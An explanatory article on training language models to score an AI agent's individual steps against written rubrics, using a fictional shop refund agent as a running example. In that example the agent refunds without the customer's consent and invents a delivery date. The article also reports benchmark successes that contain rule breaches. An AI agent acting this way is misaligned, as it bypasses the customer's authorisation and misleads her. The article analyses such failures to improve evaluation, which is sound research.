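# Language models trained to judge an agent's steps against written rubrics

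## What a rubric-conditioned step evaluator is

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly acting and reading the result, such as calling a tool and reading its output, or writing to a customer and reading the reply. A rubric-conditioned step evaluator is a second language model, trained to score each of the agent's actions against a written list of criteria. Developers can have the agent draft several actions and carry out only the one that scores highest, or they can train the agent on the scores so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Both uses depend on the quality of the scores, which is hard to check. Whether the agent finished its task is not a reliable test, because an agent can succeed despite bad steps or fail despite good ones.

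### A refund in four steps

A logged-in customer of an online shop writes that her water bottle leaks and she wants a refund. She has two recent orders. The shop's agent can open orders, issue refunds and send messages. It must follow a written store policy with three rules: the shop refunds items up to 30 days after delivery, refunds go to the original payment method, and the agent must name the amount and get a clear yes before issuing a refund. The agent takes the following steps.

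1. It opens the newer order and finds a pet bed, but no bottle.
2. It opens the older order and finds the bottle, delivered nine days ago, price 54 dollars, paid by card.
3. It refunds 54 dollars to the card, without having asked the customer to confirm.
4. It writes to the customer that 54 dollars will reach her card within two days. Nothing it has read gives a date.

The customer is fictional, but the set-up follows *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test that simulates shop and airline service desks. Each desk has a policy document, a hidden database and tools for changing the database.

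Each numbered item is a step: one action, with any reasoning the agent writes alongside it. The steps, together with the tool results and messages that come back (the observations), make up a trajectory. The model that chooses the actions is the policy, a reinforcement learning term unrelated to the store policy. An outcome reward is a single number for the finished trajectory. In τ-bench it is 1 if the final database matches the one correct end state and the agent's messages contain the required facts, and 0 otherwise. The refund agent therefore earns a 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn the full reward after issuing a return that the user never confirmed.

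A process reward is a number for an individual step, and a rubric is one way of arriving at it. Take three criteria. The step is *grounded* if everything it states or assumes appears in the conversation, the store policy or the tool results so far (weight 1). It is *compliant* if it breaks no rule of the store policy (weight 2). It is *relevant* if it serves the request the customer made (weight 1). Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a formula for combining such verdicts. With $c_j$ equal to 1 when the work meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ the criterion's weight, the score is

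$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

They apply it to whole answers, but it works as well for a step.

| Step | Grounded (1) | Compliant (2) | Relevant (1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the newer order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2. Opens the older order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3. Refunds without asking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4. Reports, with an invented date | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

If all three criteria had equal weight, steps 3 and 4 would tie at 0.67, and an unauthorised payment would score the same as a careless promise. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weighted sums brittle in practice. They got their best results by giving all the criteria at once to a judge, a general-purpose model prompted but not specially trained to evaluate, and having it return one overall rating.

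### What the rubric adds to a number

Formally, the evaluator is a function

$$s_t = E(x, h_t, a_t, R),$$

where $x$ is the task, $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$ is the history of actions and observations, $a_t$ is the step and $R$ is the rubric. An action here is everything the model writes in one turn, which is also the definition in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026): reasoning text, a tool call or a final answer. The result of the step, $o_t$, is not among the inputs. An evaluator that helps to choose an action has to score it before the tool has run. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) imposes the same limit in mathematics, where each score depends on the problem and the steps so far and never on later ones. This is why step 1 gets full marks. Opening the newer order was a sensible thing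 to do, and only the reply revealed a pet bed.

Without $R$, the function still returns a number, but the standard behind it is stored in the evaluator's weights, where nobody can read or edit it. With $R$ as an input, the shop can change its rule so that only refunds above 100 dollars need a confirmation, and the score of step 3 should rise from 0.50 to 1.00 without retraining. The separate verdicts also show which criteria a step failed. A score of 0.50 alone could mean that the step broke the store policy or that it was both ungrounded and irrelevant, and those problems need different fixes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the word "rubric" to educational measurement and defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, structured, separable from one another, and open to independent checking.

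Some evidence suggests that rubrics improve scores as well as explain them. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of several sizes rate pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one deliberately made worse. With a rubric, judges of every size rated the approved answer higher more often, and the smallest judges improved most. A model trained on a judge's 1–10 ratings without rubrics then scored 23.9 percent on a set of 1,000 clinical conversations, while one trained on rubric-guided ratings scored 35.9 percent. Part of that gain probably came from the reference answers that another model used to write the rubrics. Training with a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric yielded 31.7 percent, and training with rubrics written without reference answers yielded 32.0 percent. These experiments used general-purpose judges and whole answers, so they don't show that the scores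 of an evaluator trained on agents' steps will depend on the rubric, even though it takes one as input.

### Where the idea came from

Step-level scoring developed in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark individual lines of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and released about 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions. They trained one reward model on these labels and another only on whether final answers were right. The model trained on step labels was clearly better at picking correct solutions out of a large sample, and its picks were correct for 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems. Because human labels are expensive, later work looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how researchers first inferred labels from how often sampled continuations reach the right answer, then used tree search to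 do this more efficiently, and most recently took labels from formal proof checking.

Evaluators that read a rubric came from work on a different problem, grading free text. In 2023 researchers mostly used GPT-4 for this, but it was costly, closed, and could change without notice. In *Prometheus* (2023), Kim, Shin and colleagues trained an open 13-billion-parameter model to do the same job. The model takes an instruction, a response, a reference answer, and a rubric describing what earns each score from 1 to 5, then writes feedback and gives a score. To create the training data, they used GPT-4 to expand 50 handwritten rubrics into 1,000 and generate 100,000 responses with feedback. On 45 rubrics, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4. In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues extended the use of rubrics from grading to training. That same year,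 Web-Shepherd, an evaluator for web-browsing agents, applied checklists to single actions.

### Four things a step score can mean

A step can be good in at least four senses, and even when the task is a 54-dollar refund, it can be good in one sense and not another. The step may be correct, meaning that it contains no false statement, bad inference or mistaken tool call. It may advance the task, so that less work remains. It may satisfy the rubric. Or it may raise the chance of final success. The last column below assumes that the agent has an 80 percent chance of success, by the τ-bench standard, before it takes its first step. That figure and the later ones are made up.

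| Step | Correct | Advances the task | Rubric score | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the newer order | yes | no | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2. Opens the older order | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3. Refunds without asking | yes | yes | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4. Reports, with an invented date | no | yes | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The "yes" for step 3 under correctness is debatable. The agent chose the right item, amount and card, so the tool call itself has no fault. But *CAST* (2026), a method for labelling the actions of tool-using agents, would mark the step wrong. It counts an action as correct only if the action contains no hallucination, uses the right tool and breaks no domain rule, so its definition of correctness includes part of the rubric.

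A step can be correct without advancing the task. Under the labelling instructions of Lightman and colleagues, a step is neutral if it is reasonable and correct, and positive only if it also moves towards the solution. Early in their project, labellers built solutions one step at a time, and many got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that made hardly any progress. *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) credits each step of a faultless five-step task with one fifth of the work, and scores the odds of success on a separate scale. Progress and the odds of success can move in opposite directions. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that must leave a web page to log in before it can post a comment there. Leaving the page takes the agent further from the comment box but is the only way to succeed.

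In practice, too, an agent can complete a task while failing a rubric. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and checked each reported success for breaches of procedure, such as an ignored rule or an invented confirmation number. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes involved at least one breach. The exact share is uncertain because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents, and because Cao and colleagues' own reading of 131 cases found defects in the benchmark as well as in the agents. Still, even 27 percent is far too high to use success as a proxy for compliance.

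Unlike the other readings, the chance of success depends on which model continues from the step. A strong model may recover from a muddled step that could ruin a weaker model's attempt. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore reserve the name "process reward model" for models that judge the step itself, and call those that forecast the result value models. Usage is not settled, however. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, adopt the correctness reading but note that other authors mean the forecast.

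Which kind of label produces the more reliable evaluator depends on whether the test measures a step's correctness or its chance of leading to success. Zhang and colleagues trained evaluators on different kinds of label and gave each two tests. At finding the first error in a solution, the evaluator trained on human correctness labels scored 56.5, while the one trained on estimated chances of success scored 40.1, despite having over three times as much data. At picking the best of eight solutions, the evaluator trained on estimated chances did slightly better, with 65.9 percent correct compared with 64.9 percent for the one trained on human labels.

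A step's score can also measure either a level or a change. Step 1 of the refund scores 0.80 as a level, although it achieved nothing, and 0 as a change. Xi and colleagues call the level *promise* and the change *progress*, and train their evaluator to judge both accurately.

### Choosing actions and training on scores

In best-of-n, the policy produces n candidates and the system keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest. The candidates can be whole solutions, as in Lightman and colleagues' work, or single actions. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) selects at every turn. Suppose that at step 3 the refund agent drafts two actions: refund the money now, or ask "Shall I refund 54 dollars to your card?" Under the rubric, asking scores 1.00 and refunding 0.50, so the agent asks. But if one customer in twenty closes the chat before answering, asking leads to success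 with probability 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93, against 0.98 for refunding at once. An evaluator that accurately forecasts success will therefore pick the unauthorised refund. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so inflating every score alike does not change the choice. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) finds that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success. It also observes that a distortion that preserves the order leaves the ranking intact, though the scores can no longer be used as probabilities.

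Group-relative training changes the policy itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced its standard form, GRPO, to avoid training a separate model that predicts how well an attempt should go. The policy makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward $r_i$ counts only in comparison with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

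Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely when this quantity, called the advantage, is positive, and less likely when it is negative. For example, an agent might attempt the refund four times. In one attempt, it asks for confirmation and does everything right. Two attempts are identical to the trajectory above. In the last, the agent refunds the pet bed by mistake and gets step scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0.50. The rubric reward for each attempt is the average of its step scores.

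| Attempt | Outcome reward | Advantage | Mean rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks first, all correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| Refunds without asking | 1 | +0.58 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Refunds without asking | 1 | +0.58 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Refunds the wrong item | 0 | −1.73 | 0.63 | −1.41 |

Training on the rubric teaches the policy to ask for confirmation, while training on outcomes reinforces skipping it as strongly as asking. If all four attempts had failed, every outcome reward would equal the mean and the policy would learn nothing from them. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) points out that this is common on hard tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in groups whose rewards barely vary, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. When rubric scores are noisy, some of those small differences will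 be the evaluator's mistakes.

Averaging over an attempt loses the information about which step was at fault. Shao and colleagues also describe a version that keeps it. They normalise all the step rewards in the group together and give each step the sum of the normalised rewards from that step onwards. The unauthorised refund then counts against step 3 and also against steps 1 and 2, which were blameless. The invented date in step 4 counts against all four steps.

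### Why agents are not like mathematics

A wrong line in a proof does no harm until someone relies on it, and the solver can cross it out. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, stress that a tool call often can't be undone, as when an email has been sent or a file deleted. Xi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite contrast, arguing that agents can recover because a browser has a back button, and that a poor click is therefore hard to call incorrect. Both are right about some actions. Cao and colleagues sort an agent's actions into reading, writing and communicating, and only writing changes the state of the world. On the refund desk, steps 1 and 2 read, step 3 writes and step 4 communicates. An evaluator is of little use as a safeguard if it penalises a mistaken look at an order, which wastes a second, as heavily as a mistaken refund, which costs 54 dollars.

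Agents also act on partial information, whereas a mathematics problem states everything at the outset. In τ-bench, the agent can see the database only by querying it, and *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) notes that the simulated user may reveal what they want gradually. The effects of an action are uncertain as well. Choudhury concludes that planning several steps ahead by scoring possible continuations works for proofs but is impractical for agents, because nobody can list the future states in advance. Xi and colleagues do search this way, but they assume that the same action always has the same effect. Because the agent's information is partial, the evaluator must judge a step by what the agent could have known, and it usually knows no more than the agent does.

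Some steps that lead nowhere are still good steps. The agent that opened the newer order had no way of knowing where the bottle was. Fan and colleagues give such steps a separate neutral label, between correct and wrong, so that an agent isn't penalized for exploring. Opening the newer order once is exploration, but opening it again wastes a step when the history already shows that it contains the pet bed. This distinction is hard to draw because the two actions are identical word for word, so an evaluator can distinguish them only by the history.

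## Training an evaluator on labelled actions

An evaluator learns from steps labelled with verdicts, so its developers must first decide where the labels will come from. Instead of inferring them from final outcomes, some developers have used expert demonstrations, a larger model or human annotators. Each source biases the evaluator in its own way, and a test with labels from the same source will not reveal that bias.

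### Demonstrations and their rejected alternatives

In *Web-Shepherd*, Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) started from demonstrations by people browsing the web. They picked 50 websites that allow automated browsing and gave their annotators three hours of training. For each site, an annotator wrote 20 instructions, carried out each task in a recording tool, and wrote a short program to check for success. Project managers reviewed the results and threw out 15 percent, leaving 851 tasks. The median length was about 5 actions for easy tasks and about 20 for hard ones.

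The recordings contained clicks and typing but no reasoning, whereas agents usually write a thought before each action. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read screenshots, therefore generated a thought for each expert action after the recordings were made. Its input was the page, the action and a screenshot of the result, so the thoughts could draw on what happened after the action. The evaluator could then score well by recognising the style of the thought instead of judging the action. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, warn that such rationales can expose stylistic cues, and leave them out of their own training pairs.

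Given each instruction and the expert's trajectory, GPT-4o wrote a paragraph analysing the task and then a checklist of subgoals. Kim, Chae and colleagues wanted the checklist items to be coarse. For example, two separate clicks on filters become a single item, "filtering", so that an agent isn't penalised for applying the filters in a different order. Because 851 checklists were too few to train on, GPT-4o wrote more for 1,000 instructions from Mind2Web, an existing collection of web tasks, and for new instructions generated from the existing ones, which brought the total to 3,600.

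At each step of a demonstration, weaker models (GPT-4o-mini and several small Qwen models) proposed actions, and Kim, Chae and colleagues kept up to five that differed from the expert's as rejected actions. This gave them 30,960 rejected actions for 9,473 expert actions, or about 3.3 per expert action. The "40K preference pairs" in their abstract seem to be the sum of the two numbers, but the number of pairs is nearer 31,000. A larger share of rejected actions helped in a search experiment, where an agent succeeded on 32.1 percent of tasks with an evaluator trained on four rejected actions per expert action, compared with 24.9 percent with one trained on equal numbers.

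An action can differ from the expert's and still be right. For example, an agent can type "Sony Camera" straight into a search box or click on the box first. Kim, Chae and colleagues wrote rules to remove such cases. If the expert clicked on something, a candidate counts as wrong only if it targets another element and isn't equivalent in meaning. If the expert clicked on a box and the candidate types into the same box, and the two differ only in order, the rules exclude the candidate. Other rules are cruder. If the expert scrolled, any other kind of operation counts as wrong. They acknowledge that the rules can't guarantee correct labels. They also checked the rejected actions in their benchmark, WebRewardBench, by hand, but they used only the rules to filter the training data.

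Rules of this sort can still label a good action as rejected, as the refund example shows. Suppose the expert who demonstrates the task opens the older order first. Opening the newer order targets a different element and has a different effect, so it enters the data as a rejected action, although it was just as sensible a place to look. With enough pairs like this, the evaluator learns to predict what the expert did. That is often the same as recognising a good action, but not when several actions are equally good. The demonstrations also limit the situations in the training data. Every pair starts from a page that an expert reached on the way to success, while a real agent gets lost, and the evaluator needs to give it credit for finding its way back.

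Rejected actions can also be too easy to spot. Peng and colleagues examined the training pairs of WebArbiter, another web evaluator, which uses the same demonstrations as Web-Shepherd and also samples its wrong actions from models. Only 24.19 percent of the pairs contained two actions of the same type that both targeted elements on the page. In the other pairs, an evaluator can often find the wrong action without understanding the task, because that action names a button that doesn't exist or types where the expert clicks. The figure covers only WebArbiter, but Web-Shepherd probably has the same weakness because its sampling method is similar.

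Peng and colleagues build wrong actions from the demonstrations instead. They merge 854 successful trajectories into a map of each site that records which elements contain others and which actions followed one another. They use the map to pick an element on the current page that an agent might plausibly choose by mistake, such as the link to the 1984 film of *Dune* when the task concerns the 2021 film, or the search button before any keywords have been entered. The share of pairs with two real targets and matching action types rises to 74.60 percent. Evaluators built on six different base models did better on average when trained on this data than on WebArbiter's.

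However, the more tempting an action labelled wrong is, the more likely it is that the label is mistaken, and Peng and colleagues guard against this only lightly. They had a teacher model compare the two actions in each pair five times, and discarded the pair only if the teacher preferred the other action to the expert's every time. This removed 179 of 10,000 pairs. If the teacher preferred the other action four times out of five, the pair stayed in, with the expert's action still marked as better.

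### From a checklist to a number

Web-Shepherd first reads the user's instruction and the address of the starting page, and writes a checklist. Then, for every proposed action, it reads the checklist, the history, the current page and the agent's thought, writes a paragraph of feedback, and gives a verdict on each item. The verdict is "Yes" if the item is complete (even if an earlier step completed it), "In Progress" if there is meaningful partial progress, and "No" otherwise.

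Kim, Chae and colleagues train it to write these texts with the usual objective for language models, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss for scoring is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, C, o, a),$$

where $C$ is the checklist, $o$ the page, $a$ the proposed action, and $y$ the target text, made up of the feedback followed by the judgement. A correct token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. Since every token counts equally, a long paragraph of feedback contributes far more terms than the few words of verdict after it. Kim, Chae and colleagues don't say who wrote the target feedback and verdicts. Their annotators recorded instructions, actions and success checks, so the author was probably another model. In that case the actions are human but the item-by-item judgements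 are not.

To turn verdicts into a score, they use the probabilities that the model gives to the possible verdict words:

$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\right].$$

Here $L$ is the number of checklist items. The probability of "Yes" includes the probabilities of variants such as "Done" and "Completed". The verdicts depend on the feedback before them, which varies between samples, so the system generates five outputs and averages their scores.

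The refund agent from the earlier example has found the bottle and must either ask the customer to confirm or refund at once. The table gives made-up probabilities for a four-item checklist, with P(Yes) listed before P(In Progress).

| Checklist item | Ask first | Item score | Refund now | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order with the bottle | 0.95, 0.03 | 0.965 | 0.95, 0.03 | 0.965 |
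| Check that it is within 30 days | 0.90, 0.06 | 0.930 | 0.90, 0.06 | 0.930 |
| Get the customer's agreement | 0.10, 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Refund 54 dollars to the card | 0.02, 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.90, 0.06 | 0.930 |
| Average | | 0.63 | | 0.73 |

The unauthorised refund scores higher because it finishes a checklist item, while asking the customer only begins one. The three-criterion rubric in the previous section ranked the two actions the other way round. A checklist of subgoals gives credit for progress, and since no item can score below zero, breaking a rule doesn't lower the score. Better wording would help. If the last item were "Refund 54 dollars after the customer agrees", the two probabilities for refunding at once might each fall to 0.10, which would lower that action's average to 0.54. But Web-Shepherd writes its checklist from the instruction and the starting address,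 so it would include a rule from the shop's policy only if somebody also gave it the policy.

The first two items add 0.47 to both scores, although neither action makes progress on them. This doesn't affect the choice between the two actions. But if the same formula were used as a training reward, every later step would also get credit for the order found in step 2, because the score measures the total progress so far rather than the progress made in each step.

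Scoring with probabilities is much more accurate than counting the verdict words alone. Four items with three possible verdicts each allow only nine different totals, so counting words would leave many candidate actions tied. Kim, Chae and colleagues had their 3-billion-parameter model rank five actions, one of them the expert's. It ranked the expert's action first 60.7 percent of the time using the verdict words from one output, 77.0 percent using the probabilities from one output, and 81.2 percent using the average over five outputs. There is also some support for the half-credit verdict, "In Progress", since allowing it raised the same measure from 33.5 to 40.7 percent when GPT-4o-mini was the judge.

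### Writing a verdict or ranking a pair

There is a more established way to learn from chosen and rejected actions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, the evaluator writes nothing and gives each action a single number $r$. The probability that the expert's action $a^+$ beats the rejected action $a^-$ depends on the gap between their numbers:

$$P(a^+ \succ a^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a^+)-r(a^-))}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log P(a^+ \succ a^-).$$

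If the expert's action scores 2 and the alternative scores 1, the expert's action has a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability and loss, so training determines the order of the scores and the gaps between them, but not their overall level.

Kim, Chae and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways on the same data. The Bradley-Terry version did worse, especially on tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites outside the training data. They found that it made poor use of the checklist and responded less to progress on the task. A plausible reason is that the Bradley-Terry objective compares two actions that share a checklist and a history, so the evaluator can lower its loss with any feature that separates experts' clicks from weak models' clicks, including the clicks on nonexistent buttons that Peng and colleagues counted.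 A model that must write a verdict on each item can less easily score an action without using the checklist.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The generative version learned from written feedback and item-by-item verdicts, while the standard Bradley-Terry loss uses only which action was chosen and which was rejected. The extra supervision could account for part of the gap. In a separate experiment, Kim, Chae and colleagues removed the feedback from the generative version and its accuracy dropped substantially, which supports this explanation. They also compared the two objectives at only one model size.

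A developer can also combine text and pairs. Peng and colleagues' evaluator is trained with the next-token loss to read two candidate actions, write a comparison and name the better one. This is convenient for choosing an action, but it doesn't score a step on its own, so it can't serve directly as a process reward. Written analysis has also become common in mathematics. *R-PRM* (2025) describes an evaluator that examines where a step's data come from, whether the step fits the earlier ones and whether the calculation holds before it answers yes or no. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, agree that an evaluator should reason before it judges, but they train theirs with reinforcement learning because, they say, fine-tuning on a fixed set of labels limits how well an evaluator generalises.

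### Labels from a larger model

A larger model can label far more steps than people can, including steps an agent takes after making a mistake. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) uses this method for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its evaluator judges whether each step is logically valid and whether the retrieved evidence supports it, because an agent can reason badly from good documents or reason well from a claim that no document supports.

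They took 2,000 questions that require several linked facts and had an agent attempt each one 16 times. After they discarded incomplete attempts, 31,728 trajectories remained, with 109,664 steps. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, then wrote a rationale for each step and marked it good or bad under six criteria:

- whether the step keeps people, things and relations straight
- whether a search is specific and brings back relevant documents
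- whether reasoning extracts something useful or identifies a gap
- whether the answer follows from the documents
- whether the agent changes its approach after a failed search
- whether it answers without a successful search behind it

Kim, Lee and Kim marked a step as bad unless it earned a good mark, which 64.1 percent of steps did. They also kept labelling steps after the first error, because an agent can recover from a poor search with a better query.

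They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to produce the rationale $v_t$ and the label $r_t$, given the question $q$ and the steps so far $s_{\le t}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\psi(v_t \mid q, s_{\le t}) + \log \pi_\psi(r_t \mid q, s_{\le t}, v_t)\right].$$

The evaluator is again trained with a next-token loss, on text that gives the explanation before the verdict. It judges each step on logical soundness and grounding but returns a single label, so a developer has to read the rationale to see whether the logic or the evidence was at fault. The trained model's prompt includes these two dimensions but not the six criteria, so changing the criteria would mean relabelling the steps and retraining the model.

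The teacher, QwQ-32B, also had information that the trained evaluator lacks. It was given the correct answer and the whole trajectory, and it judged a search partly by the documents returned. The evaluator's prompt includes the current query but not its results, so for searches, which make up 71.2 percent of the steps, the evaluator has to predict part of what the teacher was given. The label is supposed to measure the quality of the step, but for searches it also partly reflects the outcome.

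Kim, Lee and Kim checked the teacher's labels in two ways. Members of their team relabelled 50 trajectories and agreed with the teacher, QwQ-32B, on 84 percent of the steps. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, relabelled 500 steps under the same rubric and agreed on 80.6 percent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 between the two models' labels. Kappa varied widely by type of step, from 0.82 for answers to 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for steps of pure reasoning.

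They attribute the low figure to the fact that deciding whether a thought adds anything useful is subjective, and note that reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit. Such steps make up just 0.5 percent of the training data, so mislabelled ones can have done little damage. But agreement is highest for answers, which a labeller can check against the correct answer, and barely above chance for steps where only the reasoning can be judged. The audit therefore supports using QwQ-32B to judge evidence and answers much more than it supports using it to judge logic.

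An evaluator trained on imperfect labels can still be useful, and this one outperformed evaluators built for other fields. Kim, Lee and Kim sampled 128 trajectories for each question and chose the answer by a vote, weighting each trajectory by the lowest score the evaluator gave any of its steps. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine two facts, the chosen answers scored 59.5 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. An unweighted vote scored 54.6, and a vote weighted by VersaPRM, an evaluator for several domains, scored 53.9. On two other question sets, the evaluator's weighting beat the unweighted vote by 2.6 and 1.6 points. When they instead kept only the trajectory with the highest score, VersaPRM and an evaluator for mathematics chose worse answers as the number of candidates grew. Their explanation is that these two evaluators check whether the reasoning is coherent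 and so reward plausible but invented claims.

*PRO-Step* also used the evaluator to train the agent. A search over possible steps produced pairs of better and worse steps, ranked by a mixture of final-answer quality and the evaluator's verdict, and training then made the better steps more likely. The agent gave exactly the right answer to 34.5 percent of questions on average over five test sets, compared with 32.7 percent when the ranking ignored the evaluator. But raising the weight on the evaluator's verdict from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the result to 31.4 percent, below the agent trained without it, and a weight of 1.0 gave 33.4 percent. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs may be as large as the effect, and the paper's significance tests cover variation between questions but not between runs.

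Among trajectories that reached the correct answer, the share with at least one flawed step fell from 40.3 to 26.8 percent. This looks like a stronger result, though QwQ-32B was again the judge, using the same criteria. The agent clearly moved towards its teacher's standard, but any mistake in that standard would have passed from the teacher to the evaluator to the agent, and then into the test unnoticed.

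### Labels from people

Human step labels avoid that circularity. Fan and colleagues collected such labels mainly to test evaluators, but also used them to train one. Their dataset, AgentProcessBench, contains 1,000 trajectories in which humans labelled each step correct, neutral or wrong. They used group-relative training on 800 of these to teach a model to label the steps. The reward was the share of steps on which the model's labels matched the human ones. The training left the form of the model's reasoning open, since no teacher's rationale served as a target. On the other 200 trajectories, the model's accuracy rose from 55.3 to 74.6 percent.

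Part of that rise may reflect how common each label is. Based on Fan and colleagues' published label shares, a model that called every step correct would match about 63 percent of the human labels. The untrained model scored lower than that, so it could have gained several points just by marking steps wrong or neutral less often. The trained model's 12 points above 63 percent are better evidence that it learned to judge.

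Fan and colleagues don't explain how they divided their data into training and test sets, so it is unclear how much better the trained evaluator is. The 1,000 trajectories come from 200 tasks, each attempted by five different agents. If they divided the data by task, 160 tasks would supply the 800 training trajectories and the other 40 would supply the 200 test trajectories. If they instead drew the same numbers of trajectories at random, about 99.8 percent of test trajectories would share a task with at least one training trajectory, and the average test trajectory would share its task with 3.2. The model could then learn a fact about a task from one attempt, such as which order holds the bottle, and use it to judge another attempt. The result shows that human labels can train an evaluator, but not whether that evaluator can judge an unfamiliar task. Even if the data was divided by task,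 the training and test sets would use the same four benchmarks and the same five agents.

Labels of this quality require skilled annotators and considerable work. Fan and colleagues required annotators to have a degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and gave each one a tutorial and a proficiency test. Two annotators labelled each trajectory independently and then discussed their disagreements. They agreed on 89.1 percent of steps, but both could see official solutions and draft labels from three models. When a separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without the drafts, its labels matched the final ones on 84.1 percent of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the drafts mostly made the work easier. The lower figure is also consistent with the drafts having some influence on the annotators, in which case the models' errors would have entered the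 human labels.

This work produced 8,509 labelled steps, less than a tenth of the number QwQ-32B labelled for *PRO-Step*. Xi and colleagues cite the expense of expert annotation as one reason to look for another source of labels.

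## Training an evaluator from final outcomes

Labeling each step takes a lot of work, but a program can often check the result of an attempt easily. That single check covers the whole trajectory, so the training method has to assign credit or blame to individual steps, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Each method for solving this problem adds an assumption about how steps combine to produce a result, and that assumption affects what the scores mean.

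### Estimating the chance of success

One approach estimates how likely the agent is to succeed after each step. Two methods from 2025, both called AgentPRM, do this. Choudhury's version runs the agent on each task many times and stores every action with the history before it. It labels each action with the average outcome of the attempts that took that action after the same history. If four attempts at the refund open the older order at the same point and three of them succeed, that action gets 0.75. An evaluator learns to predict these averages, the policy is trained using its predictions as rewards, and the cycle repeats with new attempts. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, three rounds raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 64.9 to 88.1 percent.

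Attempts soon diverge, so many of these averages probably come from a single attempt. A common remedy is to restart the agent from each step of a trajectory and run several continuations. Xi and colleagues test a version that runs 16 continuations per step and labels the step 1 if any of them succeeds. This rule is generous, since a step that leaves the agent with a 10 percent chance of success would get a 1 about 81 percent of the time.

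Their own method needs no restarts. It runs complete attempts and uses the evaluator's current predictions to fill in the labels. Let $M_t$ be the predicted chance of success after step $t$, with the actual outcome in place of the prediction at the last step. The temporal difference $\delta_t = M_t - M_{t-1}$ is the change in the prediction at step $t$. Leaving out discounting of later rewards, the new label is

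$$\hat{Q}_t = M_{t-1} + \sum_{k \ge 0} \lambda^k \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \lambda = 0.95.$$

Suppose an untrained evaluator predicts 0.5 at every step of the four-step refund, which then succeeds. The only nonzero difference is +0.5 at step 4. The labels become 0.93, 0.95, 0.975 and 1, so a single success raises the estimate for every step. On three tasks, the method with restarts used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens as Xi and colleagues' method. In simulated online shopping, searching over actions with Xi and colleagues' evaluator succeeded on 76.0 percent of tasks, compared with 70.5 percent for the evaluator trained on restarts. With only 100 test tasks, each figure has a standard error of over 4 points, so the saving in tokens is better established than the improvement in success rate.

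Both methods produce a number without any criteria, and like any forecast of success, they would favour the unauthorised refund. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) similarly trains a reward model to predict its own final score from every point in a response. The model scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people marked the first error. A much larger model trained on step labels scored 78.3.

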